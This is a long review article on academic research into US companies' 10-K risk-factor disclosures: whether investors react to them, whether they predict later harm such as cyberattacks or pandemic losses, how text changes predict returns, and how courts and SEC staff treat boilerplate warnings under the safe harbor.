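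The researchers collected 627 such sets of values from 2007 to 2011, for companies whose risk factors ranked in the top or bottom fifth for specificity. Wide ranges reliably predicted large misses only for the companies with specific risk factors. Analysts also gave these companies slightly narrower ranges, by about 3 percentage points of the base value.

This is better evidence of understanding than a price movement, because it compares a judgment with an outcome. But it is still a correlation at a single bank, and some businesses are easier both to describe precisely and to value. A pipeline company with ten-year contracts can state its exposure in dollars, and its analyst would probably know the range fairly well even if the risk-factor section were blank. The controls for size, debt and past volatility reduce this problem but don't remove it.

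### Weaker reactions after the financial crisis

Most of the academic evidence on risk factors used data from before the financial crisis. In *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019) suspected that this might explain why academics had a higher opinion of the sections than regulators did. They compared filings from 2006 to 2008 with those from 2009 to 2014. The share, option and bond markets all reacted to unexpected risk-factor disclosure in the earlier period, confirming previous findings, but all three reactions were significantly weaker in the later period.

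Beatty and colleagues separated new warnings from those that companies had repeated or dropped, and found that the decline came from the new ones. Repetition was not the cause, even though companies keep most of their text from year to year and old warnings accumulate. In the option and bond markets, reactions to dropped warnings had also weakened. The warnings companies were adding were apparently less informative to investors than those added a few years earlier.

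The warnings themselves seem to have become less closely tied to companies' condition after the crisis. The researchers compared the risk factors with companies' later Altman Z-scores, which combine several financial ratios to estimate how close a company is to bankruptcy. That relation also weakened after the crisis, which would not have happened if the text had been as informative as before and investors had simply stopped paying attention.

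A calmer economy could explain some of the change. Informative warnings are easier to detect when many companies get into trouble, as in 2008, than when most recover. The comparison can't fully separate the effects of worse writing from those of a calmer economy, but the effects measured before 2009 may no longer apply. The results on specificity don't settle the matter either, because that sample runs from 2006 to 2011 and combines years from both periods.

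### Did the text repeat what investors already knew?

The most serious objection to the favourable studies is that companies and investors may both be responding to the same events. Suppose a shipping company's main lender withdraws in January, the newspapers report it, and the company describes the problem at length in its 10-K in March. Its shares are then volatile for the rest of the year. A researcher will find that a long risk-factor section preceded high volatility, even though no investor learned anything from it.

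Researchers usually try to exclude this by controlling for the company's volatility before the filing. But Campbell and colleagues, for example, measured it over 250 trading days, most of which would have passed before the lender withdrew. If the standard deviation of daily returns was 2% for 210 days and 4% for the last 40, the figure for the whole period is

√[(210 × 2² + 40 × 4²) ÷ 250] = 2.4%

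Investors already treat the stock as a 4% risk, but the control variable is only 2.4%, so the regression can attribute the rest of the increase to the 10-K. Models of unexpected disclosure have the same weakness.

The financial crisis makes this more of a problem for the early samples. Average volatility in the study by Campbell and colleagues was about a quarter higher in the year after filing than in the year before. Statistical controls for each year remove the part of the increase that all companies shared, but not the part that arose because the crisis hit some companies harder than others. Those companies may have had more to say about debt and credit beforehand. The study was meant to establish whether investors learned which companies were more exposed from the filings or from the credit markets.

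The drop in returns that Campbell and colleagues measured in the three days around filing is much better evidence than their results for the following year. If the lender's withdrawal was already in the price, describing it again should not move the price. They also controlled for changes in earnings and in analysts' forecasts, and for the length of management's discussion, because the rest of the 10-K comes out at the same time. These controls are only partial, because the length of management's discussion doesn't show whether its news is good or bad, and a company with bad news may report it in several places.

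Hope and colleagues ran a placebo test on earlier years, which makes it unlikely that a permanent trait of the company explains their result, but the test cannot rule out a temporary cause. For example, a company that became involved in a large lawsuit in 2006 would have had a more specific risk-factor section and a more eventful filing that year, but not in 2002.

The credit default swap study has the best design for this purpose because it uses a change in the law that companies did not choose. Its finding that first-time disclosers saw the largest effect is also hard to explain by repetition. However, some of the text that looked new in 2005 may have already appeared elsewhere. Campbell and colleagues note that risk disclosures became more prominent and more concentrated in one section of the 10-K. Where companies had already given the same warnings, any reaction would reflect the convenience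 of having the risks in one list.

These checks make it unlikely that the early results come entirely from repetition, since the price, credit and analyst evidence would each have to be wrong for a different reason. The size of the effect is still uncertain. The largest estimates come from the designs most exposed to the objection about repetition, and the specificity study, which has the most controls, found a reaction of less than a tenth of a percentage point.

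### How a few informative sentences can produce an average effect

Critics who call risk-factor sections boilerplate and researchers who find that markets react to them can both be right. The studies estimate an average reaction across companies, and a few filings can produce that average even if most of the others are boilerplate.

Markets can react to new risk factors on average even when investors learn nothing from most of them. In a hypothetical sample, 1,000 companies each add a page of warnings. In 950 cases the page is routine and the share price doesn't move. In the other 50, one sentence reveals a serious problem and the price falls by 8%. The average return is −0.4%, which a study of this size could probably detect, although investors learned nothing from 95% of the new pages and a much larger share of the new sentences.

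Now suppose that the 50 troubled companies each add two pages, because their lawyers surround the important sentence with further warnings. Longer additions will then predict larger price falls, even though the extra text gives investors no information. If one of the other 950 companies added a second routine page, its share price would still not move, and if a troubled company cut everything except the important sentence, investors would react just as much. Such results therefore don't show that longer sections are better or that shorter ones would deprive investors of information.

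An average can also understate how much investors learn. If half of the informative warnings raise perceived risk and half lower it, the average effect will be close to zero even though investors learned from all of them. It was therefore useful that Bao and Datta tested each type of risk separately.

The average also doesn't show how hard it is to find the important sentence. Hope and colleagues cite earlier research finding that prices reflect information less completely when it is hard to extract. A large fund can run a program over every filing on the day it appears, but someone investing their savings has to read 5,000 words or more and may reasonably decide not to. The market can therefore react quickly even if most shareholders never see the warning. Cazier and colleagues point out that if long, generic sections have costs in the market, companies that keep writing them must be getting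 some offsetting benefit.

### Newer ways to read the text

The useful part of each section may be a small fraction of it, so researchers have recently tried to measure what the text means instead of how long it is. In *Risk Factors that Matter*, Lopez-Lira (2018) used machine learning to identify the types of risk that companies disclose and to estimate each company's exposure to each type. He then built portfolios of shares to represent the individual risks and used those for risks that affect many companies at once to explain differences in returns.

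This approach treats risk-factor sections as a description of the economy. If hundreds of companies say they depend on the same raw material, their shares may move together when its price changes, and researchers can use the text to see why. This would work even if no investor learned anything from a filing, because the companies could be describing exposures the market had already priced. Success therefore shows that the text contains information, but not that investors got the information from it.

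Language models extend the method by turning each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers even if they share few words. A program called BERTopic groups these lists into topics, and researchers have used it on risk-factor sections to estimate the return investors require from each company. Such a program can group "our founder alone knows the recipe" with "we depend on key personnel" as the same risk, which a count of shared phrases would miss. But it may also erase the difference between them, even though the first is far more useful to an investor.

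Two problems make these scores hard to interpret. First, researchers have lacked a common public test of whether the categories a program finds match risks a financial analyst would recognise. Second, hindsight can affect a language model's answers. The training data of a 2025 model may include many accounts of the failure of Lehman Brothers, so its rating of how alarming a bank's warnings from early 2008 were may depend on events no investor could have known about. Researchers can avoid this by testing the model on filings that appeared after its training ended, but that leaves only a short period in which to observe what happened next.

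## Do the warnings foretell later harm, and do readers notice when they change?

The market's reaction to a filing depends on what investors already knew and whether they read it. Researchers can test the text itself by checking whether companies that warn of a harm later suffer it more often than companies that don't. They can also look for signs that readers notice when the wording changes from year to year.

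Testing whether warnings foretell harm requires a comparison group. A company that lists every possible misfortune will have warned of whichever one occurs, so a warning that comes true shows little by itself. A warning is informative only if the harm it describes is more common among companies that gave the warning, or more common soon after they added it.

### New warnings and later bad news

In the working paper *Risk Fact or Fiction*, Gaulin (2019) tracked when companies added and removed individual risk factors. Managers timed both changes to match when they could expect the adverse outcome. The removals are more surprising, because a company that wanted only legal protection would delete nothing.

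Gaulin also found that companies responded to enforcement actions as one would expect if they used risk factors to protect themselves against lawsuits, and that the effect lasted several years. After actions by public authorities, companies did not add risk factors overall, but they wrote more specifically and used more numbers.

New warnings are easier to identify in quarterly reports, where companies only have to report material changes to their risk factors. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* found that these updates tended to come before unexpectedly poor earnings.

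A warning can also be followed by the opposite of the harm it describes. Companies that disclosed tax risks in their filings from 2005 to 2010 paid less tax in cash over the next three years, probably because companies with aggressive tax arrangements have the most to warn about, and most of those arrangements succeed. The warnings correctly identified uncertain tax positions, but an investor who read them as forecasts of higher tax bills would have been wrong.

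### Cybersecurity warnings and later attacks

Cyberattacks make a good test case because outsiders can often establish whether one happened. Florackis, Louca and colleagues (2020), in *Cybersecurity Risk*, scored companies' filings from 2007 to 2018 by how closely their warnings resembled those of companies that hackers had recently attacked. The method has four steps:

1. Extract the sentences about cybersecurity from each risk-factor section, using terms such as "hacker" and "unauthorized access". A sentence with the word "attack" counts only if it also contains "cyber" and does not contain "terrorist".
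2. Identify the companies that suffered a major attack in the year before the filing, and take the cybersecurity passages they had written beforehand.
3. Count how often each of 3,210 word roots occurs in each passage, and calculate the cosine similarity between the company's passage and each victim's.
4. Average the results.

If *a* and *b* are the word counts of two passages,

Cosine similarity = Σ(aᵢ × bᵢ) ÷ (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

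The result is 0 if the passages have no words in common and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions.

A company whose score was one standard deviation higher was 93% more likely to be attacked in the following year. Attacks are rare in these data, which record 175 across about 35,000 annual filings, so the probability rises from roughly 1 in 200 to 1 in 100. The score helps rank companies by risk, but even a high-scoring company will probably have no recorded attack in the following year.

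The researchers controlled for company size, industry and previous attacks. The result also held for less publicised attacks, whose victims they had not used to build the score. The attack records are still a weakness because they cover only publicly known breaches in which hackers obtained personal information. Companies with millions of customers are more likely to appear in such records, and they may also have lawyers who write thorough warnings.

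A high score means that a company's wording overlaps with that of other companies. In this case the overlap is informative, because companies with similar weaknesses describe them in similar words, though the measure of standardization would count it against the company as boilerplate. Walgreens Boots Alliance, which had the highest score, acknowledged that it and its business partners had experienced threats to their data and systems. Weyerhaeuser, a timber company with the lowest score, wrote that its security measures were adequate.

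Investors seem to have known about some of this exposure. Shares of companies with high scores returned up to 8.3% a year more than shares of companies with no cybersecurity warnings, but did badly on days when Google searches about hackers and data breaches surged. Florackis and colleagues interpret the extra return as compensation for bearing the risk. The extra return doesn't show that investors learned about the risk from the filings.

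In December 2020, after the study's main period, the software company SolarWinds disclosed that hackers had compromised its network-management product, putting its customers at risk. Over three days, the stocks of companies with the highest earlier scores lost about 1.5 percentage points relative to those with the lowest. The 38 listed companies the researchers identified as customers also had higher scores than other companies. This evidence is weaker than the main result, since companies that buy network software naturally write more about networks. Portfolios built on a different text-based measure of cyber risk did not react significantly to the attack.

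### Who had warned of a pandemic?

Before COVID-19, most companies did not mention pandemics in their risk factors, although the danger was well known, if rare. Of 2,427 10-K filings from 2018, only 509, or 21%, used any of 18 terms such as "pandemic", "epidemic", "SARS" and "avian flu" in the risk-factor section. The count excludes industries such as health care and drugs, where these words are part of ordinary business.

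Industries with more warnings about the risk did not tend to have lower returns when the market collapsed between 3 February and 23 March 2020. The correlation between warnings and returns was slightly positive, at 0.14. With fewer than 50 industries, a correlation that small is indistinguishable from zero.

| Industry | Companies that mentioned a pandemic term in 2018 | What happened in early 2020 |
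|---|---|---|
| Restaurants and hotels | 75% | Many had to close |
| Food | 68% | Shares fell less than in almost any other industry |
| Oil | Under 6% | Shares fell nearly 60%, the most of any industry |
| Coal, gold, textiles | 0% | No company had used any of the terms |

However, a search for disease words can miss a relevant warning. An oil company that warned of a collapse in demand described what hurt it in 2020, even if it never considered a virus as the cause. The pandemic wasn't the only thing that hurt oil companies that year, because Saudi Arabia and Russia also started a price war in March. Food companies may have mentioned disease because it could contaminate their products or disrupt supply, and then sold more when the pandemic led people to eat at home.

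Research that used the whole section rather than searching for disease words had more success. *Firm-Level Risk Exposures and Stock Returns in the Wake of COVID-19* (2020) used pre-pandemic risk factors to work out what each company depended on. Bad news about the virus lowered the share prices of companies exposed to travel, traditional retail, aircraft production or energy supply, and raised those of companies exposed to online commerce and web services. The descriptions of ordinary business risks therefore contained information about how the pandemic would affect each company. But the researchers identified the relevant words partly through machine learning trained on known outcomes, whereas an investor in 2019 would have had to guess which words would matter.

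An industry average also hides important differences between companies. According to KLU's *COVID-19 Paper*, a German university's summary of research by Theile, Hoberg and Himme, companies that had disclosed the risk of an epidemic or pandemic in 2019 did worse when COVID-19 struck, but good news about the disclosed risk clearly helped their shares. Their warnings had apparently identified a real sensitivity, though most exposed companies had not given one.

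### How *Lazy Prices* measures changes

The second test asks whether anyone notices when a company rewrites its text. In a financial table, last year's figures usually appear beside this year's, so a reader sees at once what has changed. With text, the reader has to find the old filing and compare the two. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018), in *Lazy Prices*, examined whether investors do this, using the annual and quarterly reports that US companies filed from 1995 to 2014. Their main test works as follows:

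1. Compare each report with the company's report for the same period a year earlier, so that seasonal differences do not count as changes.
2. Calculate how similar the two texts are.
3. Each month, rank companies by similarity and divide them into five groups.
4. Put each company's shares into its group in the month after it files, and keep them there for three months.
5. Buy the shares of the companies that changed least and sell short those of the companies that changed most. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price.
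6. Calculate the portfolio's abnormal return, called alpha.

The researchers used four measures of similarity, including cosine similarity and Jaccard similarity. Jaccard similarity uses the same formula as resemblance but counts single words instead of three-word phrases. In their example, "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" share five of six different words, so the Jaccard score is 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83 and the cosine score is 5 ÷ (√5 × √6) = 0.91. Resemblance would be only 1 ÷ 6 = 0.17, because the extra word breaks up most of the phrases.

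Of the other two measures, one counts the edits needed to turn one text into the other, and one counts the words that a program such as Microsoft Word marks as changed. None of the four measures accounts for meaning, so replacing "increase" with "grow" affects the score as much as replacing it with "decrease".

### What happened after companies changed their text

Shares of companies that changed their reports most did worse over the following months than shares of companies that changed them least. The table gives the difference in monthly alpha, after adjusting for five standard factors. Ranges cover the different similarity measures and two ways of weighting the shares.

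| Text or companies compared | Monthly difference |
|---|---|
| Whole report, 1995–2014 | 0.27% to 0.51% |
| Management's discussion of results, 1995–2014 | 0.12% to 0.33% |
| Risk factors, 2003–2014 | 0.56% to 1.11% |
| Whole report, companies that explicitly compare their figures with last year's | 0.09% (not significant) |
| Whole report, other companies | 0.53% |

Changes to risk factors were more strongly related to later returns than changes to management's discussion, although companies rewrite the discussion more. The paper's best-known figure, 1.88% a month or over 22% a year for risk factors over the full period, is the largest of several estimates, and Cohen and colleagues describe their evidence on individual sections as suggestive. The period also begins ten years before the 2005 rule, so the early years probably depend on a smaller and less typical group of companies.

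The estimates for 2003 to 2014 in the *Internet Appendix for "Lazy Prices"* are a better guide. They range from 7% to 14% a year, and five of the eight are statistically significant at the 5% level.

Judged by their vocabulary, 86% of the changes were negative in tone. The other 14% were positive and preceded higher returns. Shareholders mostly sue over bad news that a company failed to disclose, so lawyers have more reason to insist on adding a warning than a reason for optimism. Companies that changed their filings more also had lower profits and sales two quarters later, and there was some evidence that more of them went bankrupt.

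Baxter International, a medical-products company, is the paper's main example. Its 10-K of February 2010 mentioned its Colleague infusion pump 79 times, up from 28 a year earlier, and the US Food and Drug Administration 48 times, up from 28. The company had previously warned of "additional charges" and now warned of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The share price didn't react. The *New York Times* reported in late April that the regulator was tightening its oversight of such pumps, and in early May that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. The shares lost more than 20% in about two weeks.

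### Why the delay suggests inattention

Cohen and colleagues found no average price reaction around the filing date. Investors often underreact to news, but the price usually moves at once and then drifts further in the same direction. Here the losses came over the following months, often when earnings or news reports revealed the problem, and the shares didn't recover. Investors seem to have learned from the later news what they could already have learned from the filing.

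Higher risk cannot easily explain why the companies that changed their text had lower returns. Investors normally demand a higher return for holding riskier shares, and these companies apparently had more bankruptcies. High trading costs do not explain the lower returns either, since these companies were larger on average than those that changed little, and their shares were cheap to borrow.

Download records give more direct evidence. Loughran and McDonald (2017), cited by Cohen and colleagues, found that investors downloaded the average company's annual report from the SEC's website only 28.4 times right after its release, excluding automated requests. This count understates readership because investors can get the same text from services such as Bloomberg. Even if few investors read the report, a few large funds may be enough to move the share price.

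Cohen and colleagues used the same kind of records to estimate how many readers were comparing filings. They calculated the share of each report's downloaders who had also downloaded the previous year's report. By one measure of similarity, changes in the text predicted later returns about 22% less strongly when this share was one standard deviation higher. The effect was significant at the 5% level for only two of the four similarity measures.

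The appendix separates companies whose investors downloaded both years' reports from those whose investors did not. Among the companies that had changed their text most, shares in the first group fell by 0.19% within three days of filing. Shares in the second group barely moved in those three days but lost 0.27% over 30 days. One would expect this if the information reaches the price as soon as somebody looks for it.

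Among companies that explicitly compared their figures with last year's, changes in the reports did not predict later returns, perhaps because phrases such as "compared to last year" direct readers to what is different. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* found lower returns around the filing date for companies that updated their risk factors, and in a quarterly report the update stands apart from the old text. Both results suggest that readers respond to changes they can see, which is why unannounced changes to AI safety frameworks are also a concern.

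### Why a change can tell more than the full text

A company has legal reasons to keep the section up to date even if few people read it, so every year somebody has to ask managers what has changed since the last filing. This can add information to the text even if no investor asked for it.

A change to a warning is easier to interpret than the full text because companies normally copy what they wrote before. Someone has to decide to add a word such as "substantial", and usually someone else has to approve it, so there was probably a reason for the addition. In an invented example, 1,000 manufacturers all warn that a regulator could order a recall, and 20 of them have one the following year. The warning doesn't help an investor choose among them, because the chance is 2% for every company that gives it. If 50 of the companies had rewritten the warning, and 10 of the 20 recalls occurred among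 them, the recall rate would be 20% for the companies that rewrote it and about 1% for the rest.

| | Companies | Recalls | Chance of a recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrote the warning | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Left it unchanged | 950 | 10 | 1.1% |

Companies that rewrite the warning have ten times the average risk of a recall. Still, four out of five rewrites are not followed by a recall, and half of the recalls happen at companies that did not change the text.

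This reasoning depends on most companies leaving their text alone. If all 1,000 manufacturers polished their wording every year, readers would learn nothing from an edit. The repetition that critics dislike therefore makes changes more informative. Some edits also reflect drafting choices rather than new risks. According to the appendix, companies with in-house lawyers changed their reports more from year to year, but their risks may not have changed more.

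Measuring single risk factors can reduce this noise. *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium* (2022) tracked changes in individual items, including their position in the section. Moving a warning from twentieth place to second barely changes a count of words or phrases, but it may mean that managers are more worried. Larger changes in individual risk factors were associated with a lower variance risk premium, the extra charge for uncertainty in option prices. The changes also helped predict the shares' future volatility, and word counts did not capture the same information. So option traders, at least, seem to learn something from the changes.

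### Has the effect lasted?

The *Lazy Prices* sample ends in 2014, and investors have since had time to act on the finding. McLean and Pontiff (2016) found that patterns of this kind generally weaken after researchers publish them. This may have happened with cybersecurity scores. A portfolio built on a later measure of cyber risk performed particularly well before November 2020, when the first paper on the subject appeared online.

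There is little evidence on *Lazy Prices* itself. Sun, working with a student trading group at the University of California, San Diego, tested a strategy based on the paper from January 2020 to June 2026. The strategy earned more for the risk taken than an S&P 500 index fund. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of text changes, because the size or type of companies a strategy holds can also help it beat the index. A proper replication would repeat the original test on later filings with the same adjustments.

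### When machines do the reading

Language models remove much of the work that may have kept investors from comparing filings. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023) had a ChatGPT model summarise companies' discussions of their results and transcripts of calls with analysts. The summaries were much shorter than the originals, and their tone explained the share-price reaction better than the originals' tone did. The researchers called the proportion of text removed "bloat", and found that prices reflected information less efficiently when bloat was higher.

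Models can also sort sentences by the kind of claim they make, which word counts do badly. In *Fact, Opinion, and the Function of Securities Law*, Badawi and Baker (2026) trained a version of BERT, an older and smaller language model, to classify sentences as fact or opinion. For example, "We lost our largest customer in March" counts as fact, and "we believe competition may intensify" as opinion. They applied the model to 17,276 annual reports from 2007 to 2021.

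Companies that increased the factual language in their risk factors had higher abnormal returns in the following weeks, though shareholders were also more likely to sue them. In *Lazy Prices*, changes preceded losses. The results may differ because the earlier similarity scores don't distinguish adding facts from adding vague warnings. A factual account may also reassure investors who had feared something worse.

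If enough investors use language models to compare filings, prices should begin to react on the filing date, and the later losses that Cohen and colleagues found should shrink. Badawi and Baker's data end before such tools became common, and the returns in them still took weeks to appear.

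## Does boilerplate protect companies from liability?

Badawi and Baker linked more factual risk factors to lawsuits, which gives companies a reason to stay vague if vague warnings hold up in court. Research on rulings up to 2015 suggests that they often did, even though Congress meant to protect only meaningful warnings. Judges have been less forgiving when a company warns that something might happen when it knows it already has.

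### Two defences for failed forecasts

When a company's sales forecast turns out to be wrong, its shares may fall. Shareholders who bought at the higher price can sue for fraud, but they must show that the company intentionally or recklessly misled them about something material. Courts find forecasts hard to judge because even an honest one can turn out badly wrong.

Judges developed the first defence, the bespeaks-caution doctrine. Under it, a company is not liable for a misleading forecast if it gave adequate warnings alongside it. Courts treat the forecast as immaterial because a reasonable investor who read the warnings would not have relied on it. A federal appeals court applied the doctrine in 1993 to a suit over one of Donald Trump's casinos.

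Congress wrote a similar defence into the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 78u–5*, a company has two main ways to escape liability for a forward-looking statement:

1. It identified the statement as forward-looking and accompanied it with "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the results differ materially.
2. The shareholders fail to prove that an executive officer made or approved the statement while actually knowing that it was false or misleading.

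The word "or" joins the two, and most courts read it literally. An executive who knew that a forecast was false can therefore escape liability if the warnings were good enough, and a company with poor warnings can escape it if nobody can prove what its executives knew. In *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that a company must show that its warnings were "not boilerplate and conveyed substantive information". American Express won anyway, because the shareholders had not adequately alleged that it knew its statement was misleading.

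The safe harbor covers forecasts, plans and the assumptions behind them. It excludes statements in a company's formal accounts, in its first sale of shares to the public, and in a tender offer, a public bid to buy shares from existing holders. The older doctrine can still help a company in some of these cases. The safe harbor also applies only to private lawsuits, so it doesn't protect a company if the SEC sues.

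### What Congress meant by "meaningful"

The members of Congress who settled the final text of the 1995 act wrote in their conference report, which judges often consult, that "boilerplate warnings will not suffice". A warning had to give substantive information about factors that could realistically make the forecast wrong, such as information about the company's business. But it did not have to list every such factor, and a company would not lose its protection merely because the warning omitted the problem that eventually occurred.

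The committee worried that companies had stopped talking about the future. It cited a study in which more than two thirds of venture capital firms were reluctant to discuss their performance because they feared lawsuits. It also quoted a complaint that lawyers scrubbed filings to make them "as milquetoast as possible". Atkins made almost the same complaint about risk factors thirty years later.

The committee also wanted judges to decide these cases early by reading the company's words, without asking what its executives had known. A company can ask the judge to dismiss a suit before discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and make its witnesses available for questioning. The judge then assumes that the shareholders' factual claims are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. A dismissal at this point spares the company from having to search its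 executives' emails. Otherwise, the company faces a long and costly process, and it may prefer to settle even if it expects to win at trial.

In *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, Cazier, McMullin and Treu compared lawsuits from 1996 to 2015 to measure how much a ruling on the warnings affects the chance of dismissal. They controlled for the company's size, industry, riskiness and other characteristics. If the judge found the warnings inadequate, the odds of dismissal were about a seventh of what they would otherwise have been. That would lower a 75% chance of dismissal to about 29%.

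### The difficulty in *Asher v. Baxter*

Baxter International, the medical-products company whose infusion pump was the main example in *Lazy Prices*, had already been the defendant in a leading case over what "meaningful" means. In November 2001 it forecast that in 2002 its revenue would grow by a percentage in the low teens and its earnings per share by one in the mid-teens. On 18 July 2002 it reported a disappointing second quarter, and its shares fell from $43 to $32.

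Shareholders alleged that Baxter had not disclosed several problems. Its kidney-care division had missed internal budgets for years. The company had closed two plants that were its main source of low-cost dialysis products. In March 2002, a sterility failure had also forced it to destroy several batches of a major product, at a cost of more than $10 million.

Baxter pointed to the warnings in its 10-K, which covered interest rates, competition, manufacturing capacity, new plant openings, government policy and many other matters, including legal developments concerning three named series of dialysis filters. The trial judge considered the warnings sufficient and dismissed the suit, but the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court in Chicago, revived it in 2004.

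Judge Easterbrook (2004) wrote in *Asher v. Baxter International Incorporated* that the requirement of meaningful warnings was "not itself meaningful". A company needs the safe harbor only if its forecast was misleading. But if the company had warned of everything that could upset the forecast, the forecast would not have misled anyone. Shareholders can therefore always argue that the warnings were inadequate, and if judges always accepted that argument, the safe harbor would have no effect.

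Easterbrook rejected both sides' proposed tests. The shareholders wanted warnings that covered what went wrong, which would require companies to predict the future. Baxter argued that mentioning the relevant parts of its business was enough. On that view, a company could list all its product lines, say that any of them might have problems, and be protected from liability even with "a precipice" in sight.

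Baxter also did not have to tell investors everything they might find useful. It could have published the range of its internal estimates, or the chance that growth would be below 10%. Easterbrook thought this would have helped professional investors price the shares, but the act did not require it. More detail can also harm shareholders. If Baxter had explained the sterility failure and how it was restoring production, competitors could have learned from its mistake.

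He read the act as requiring Baxter to identify its principal risks as they stood when it made the forecast. The judges could not tell from the 10-K whether Baxter had done so, and they noticed that its warnings had not changed when the plants closed or when the sterility failure occurred. The shareholders were therefore entitled to discovery before a judge decided whether the safe harbor applied.

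That outcome is hard to reconcile with the conference report, which rejected letting plaintiffs use discovery to find out which risks a company had known about. The two aims of the 1995 act conflict here. Easterbrook's test gives companies a reason to keep their warnings specific and current, but judges often need internal documents to apply it. Judges can decide quickly if they look only at the published text, but then they have to approve warnings that merely look thorough.

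The decision alarmed business groups. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supports limits on such lawsuits, asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, but the Court declined in March 2005 (WLF, *Baxter International Inc. v. Asher*, 2005). A defence lawyer at Paul Weiss later wrote that fears that the safe harbor would end had not come true.

Easterbrook did help companies on another point, by rejecting the shareholders' argument that warnings published elsewhere did not "accompany" the forecasts. Most of Baxter's press releases only referred to the warnings in its 10-K, and its executives' oral statements did not even do that. But none of the shareholders claimed to have read the press releases. They claimed that the forecasts had raised the price they paid, and Easterbrook replied that the same price would also have reflected the warnings. If the market ignored public warnings, it was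 inefficient, and their claim would fail for that reason.

This loose reading of "accompany" depends on prices absorbing the text of a 10-K promptly, which the delays in *Lazy Prices* call into question.

### How judges explain their rulings

Cazier and colleagues read over 500 opinions published from 1996 to 2015 in suits about forward-looking statements. Judges ruled explicitly on the company's warnings in 409 of them, finding the warnings adequate in 264 and inadequate in 145. The table gives the judges' main reasons, and the percentages overlap because some judges gave several.

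| Ruling | Reason | Opinions | Share of such rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | The company warned of risks that could make results vary | 94 | 36% |
| Adequate | The warnings were specific or tailored | 57 | 22% |
| Adequate | They included the risk that occurred | 56 | 21% |
| Adequate | No clear explanation | 47 | 18% |
| Adequate | They were long or numerous | 30 | 11% |
| Adequate | They resembled wording that earlier courts had approved | 13 | 5% |
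| Inadequate | The company left out a material risk | 51 | 35% |
| Inadequate | It left out facts, which made the warnings misleading | 46 | 32% |
| Inadequate | It gave no warning with the forecast | 35 | 24% |
| Inadequate | The warnings were vague or boilerplate | 35 | 24% |
| Inadequate | It described as a risk something already happening | 20 | 14% |

Judges sometimes reject warnings as boilerplate, as Congress intended, but they more often object that a risk is missing. The easiest way for a company to avoid that objection is to write a longer list in broader terms. Length can also impress a judge. A judge who dismissed a suit against Motorola noted that the company's risk factors were specific and ran to more than eight pages. Copying can help too. Fusion-io won partly because its warnings were almost identical to wording that the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and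 other western states, had already approved.

### Which wording does better in court

The researchers then tested whether these habits were reflected in case outcomes. They started with 328 lawsuits filed since 2006, when Item 1A was in place. They excluded cases that had missing data, did not concern forward-looking statements, or had no explicit ruling from the judge on the warnings, leaving 144 lawsuits and 231 10-K filings.

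The study measured how standardized each filing was, and how long and specific it was compared with the most similar company's filing. It then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature was related to the chance that the judge would find the warnings inadequate, controlling for the company's risk, industry and region, the year, and the subjects of the warnings.

| Change from the first to the third quartile | What the change means | Chance of an adverse ruling |
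|---|---|---|
| Longer text | From 31% shorter than the comparable company's section to 63% longer | 7.6 percentage points lower |
| Less specific text | About 12 fewer names or figures per 1,000 words | 13.7 percentage points lower |
| More standardized text | From 45% of words in standardized sentences to 64% | No significant change |

The result for specificity was significant at the 1% level, while the result for length was significant only at the 10% level in the full model. The length result was stronger when the researchers did not control for subject.

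They say vague text helps companies mainly because it covers more outcomes. A warning about "disruption at our suppliers" applies to a strike, a fire or a bankruptcy anywhere. A warning about a strike at one factory in Ohio helps the company less if a different factory burns down. They say long text helps partly because judges use length as a rule of thumb. A long list is also less likely to omit the risk that later matters.

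Vague text seems to protect companies in court mainly by leaving out the names of people, places and organisations, rather than figures. Hope and colleagues found that investors reacted to sums of money and dates but not significantly to names. If both results are right, a company could add the details investors use most without losing much legal protection. The evidence for this is thin because neither study was designed to compare the effects of the two kinds of detail across markets and courts.

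### Which wording avoids an SEC comment letter

SEC staff also assess risk factors when they review 10-Ks, and they see far more filings than judges do. The second part of the research covered 33,725 company-years from 2005 to 2015. Companies received a comment letter about their risk factors in 1,607 of these, or 4.8%.

When SEC staff do send comment letters, they usually ask for more text. A random sample of 200 letters contained 84 requests for greater specificity, 83 for clarification, 57 for an additional risk and 40 for the removal of qualifying language, but only 7 for the removal of a risk factor. A company that wants to avoid such a letter therefore has little reason to delete risk factors.

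Although staff often ask for specific detail, companies with more specific text were no less likely to receive a letter. Companies whose wording resembled that of their industry peers received fewer letters. Moving from the first to the third quartile of standardization lowered the chance of a letter by about 0.5 percentage points, or about a tenth of the average rate.

The way the SEC organises its reviews may explain this. Its staff work in offices that specialise by industry, so they see many similar companies and may come to treat the usual wording as normal. They would then ask for more detail only when they notice unusual text. The findings fit this explanation: wording common within an industry was associated with fewer letters, while wording common across the whole market was not.

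The researchers also considered whether these companies received fewer reviews. The SEC reviews each company at least once every three years but does not announce which ones it is reviewing. The researchers repeated the test using only companies that had received a comment letter on some subject that year, which meant the staff had looked at their filings, and found a similar result.

Accounting firms may help spread the safe wording. A director at one of the four largest told the researchers that the firm keeps a database of risk factors for clients to consult. It also collects SEC comment letters, which it can use to estimate how likely a client's draft is to attract one.

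### How far the evidence goes

Cazier and colleagues warn that their results are correlations. Longer or vaguer risk factors may be better in some way that judges notice but the model does not measure. For instance, a company with an excellent legal department might write general warnings and also argue its cases well, and its success in court would then look like an effect of the warnings.

The court results are also less precise than they look. Filings from the same lawsuit share one ruling, so there were only 144 independent decisions. The full model has dozens of control variables, including 20 for the subjects of the warnings, which is a lot for a sample of that size. All the companies had also already been sued, so the study would miss any benefit from precise warnings discouraging shareholders from suing.

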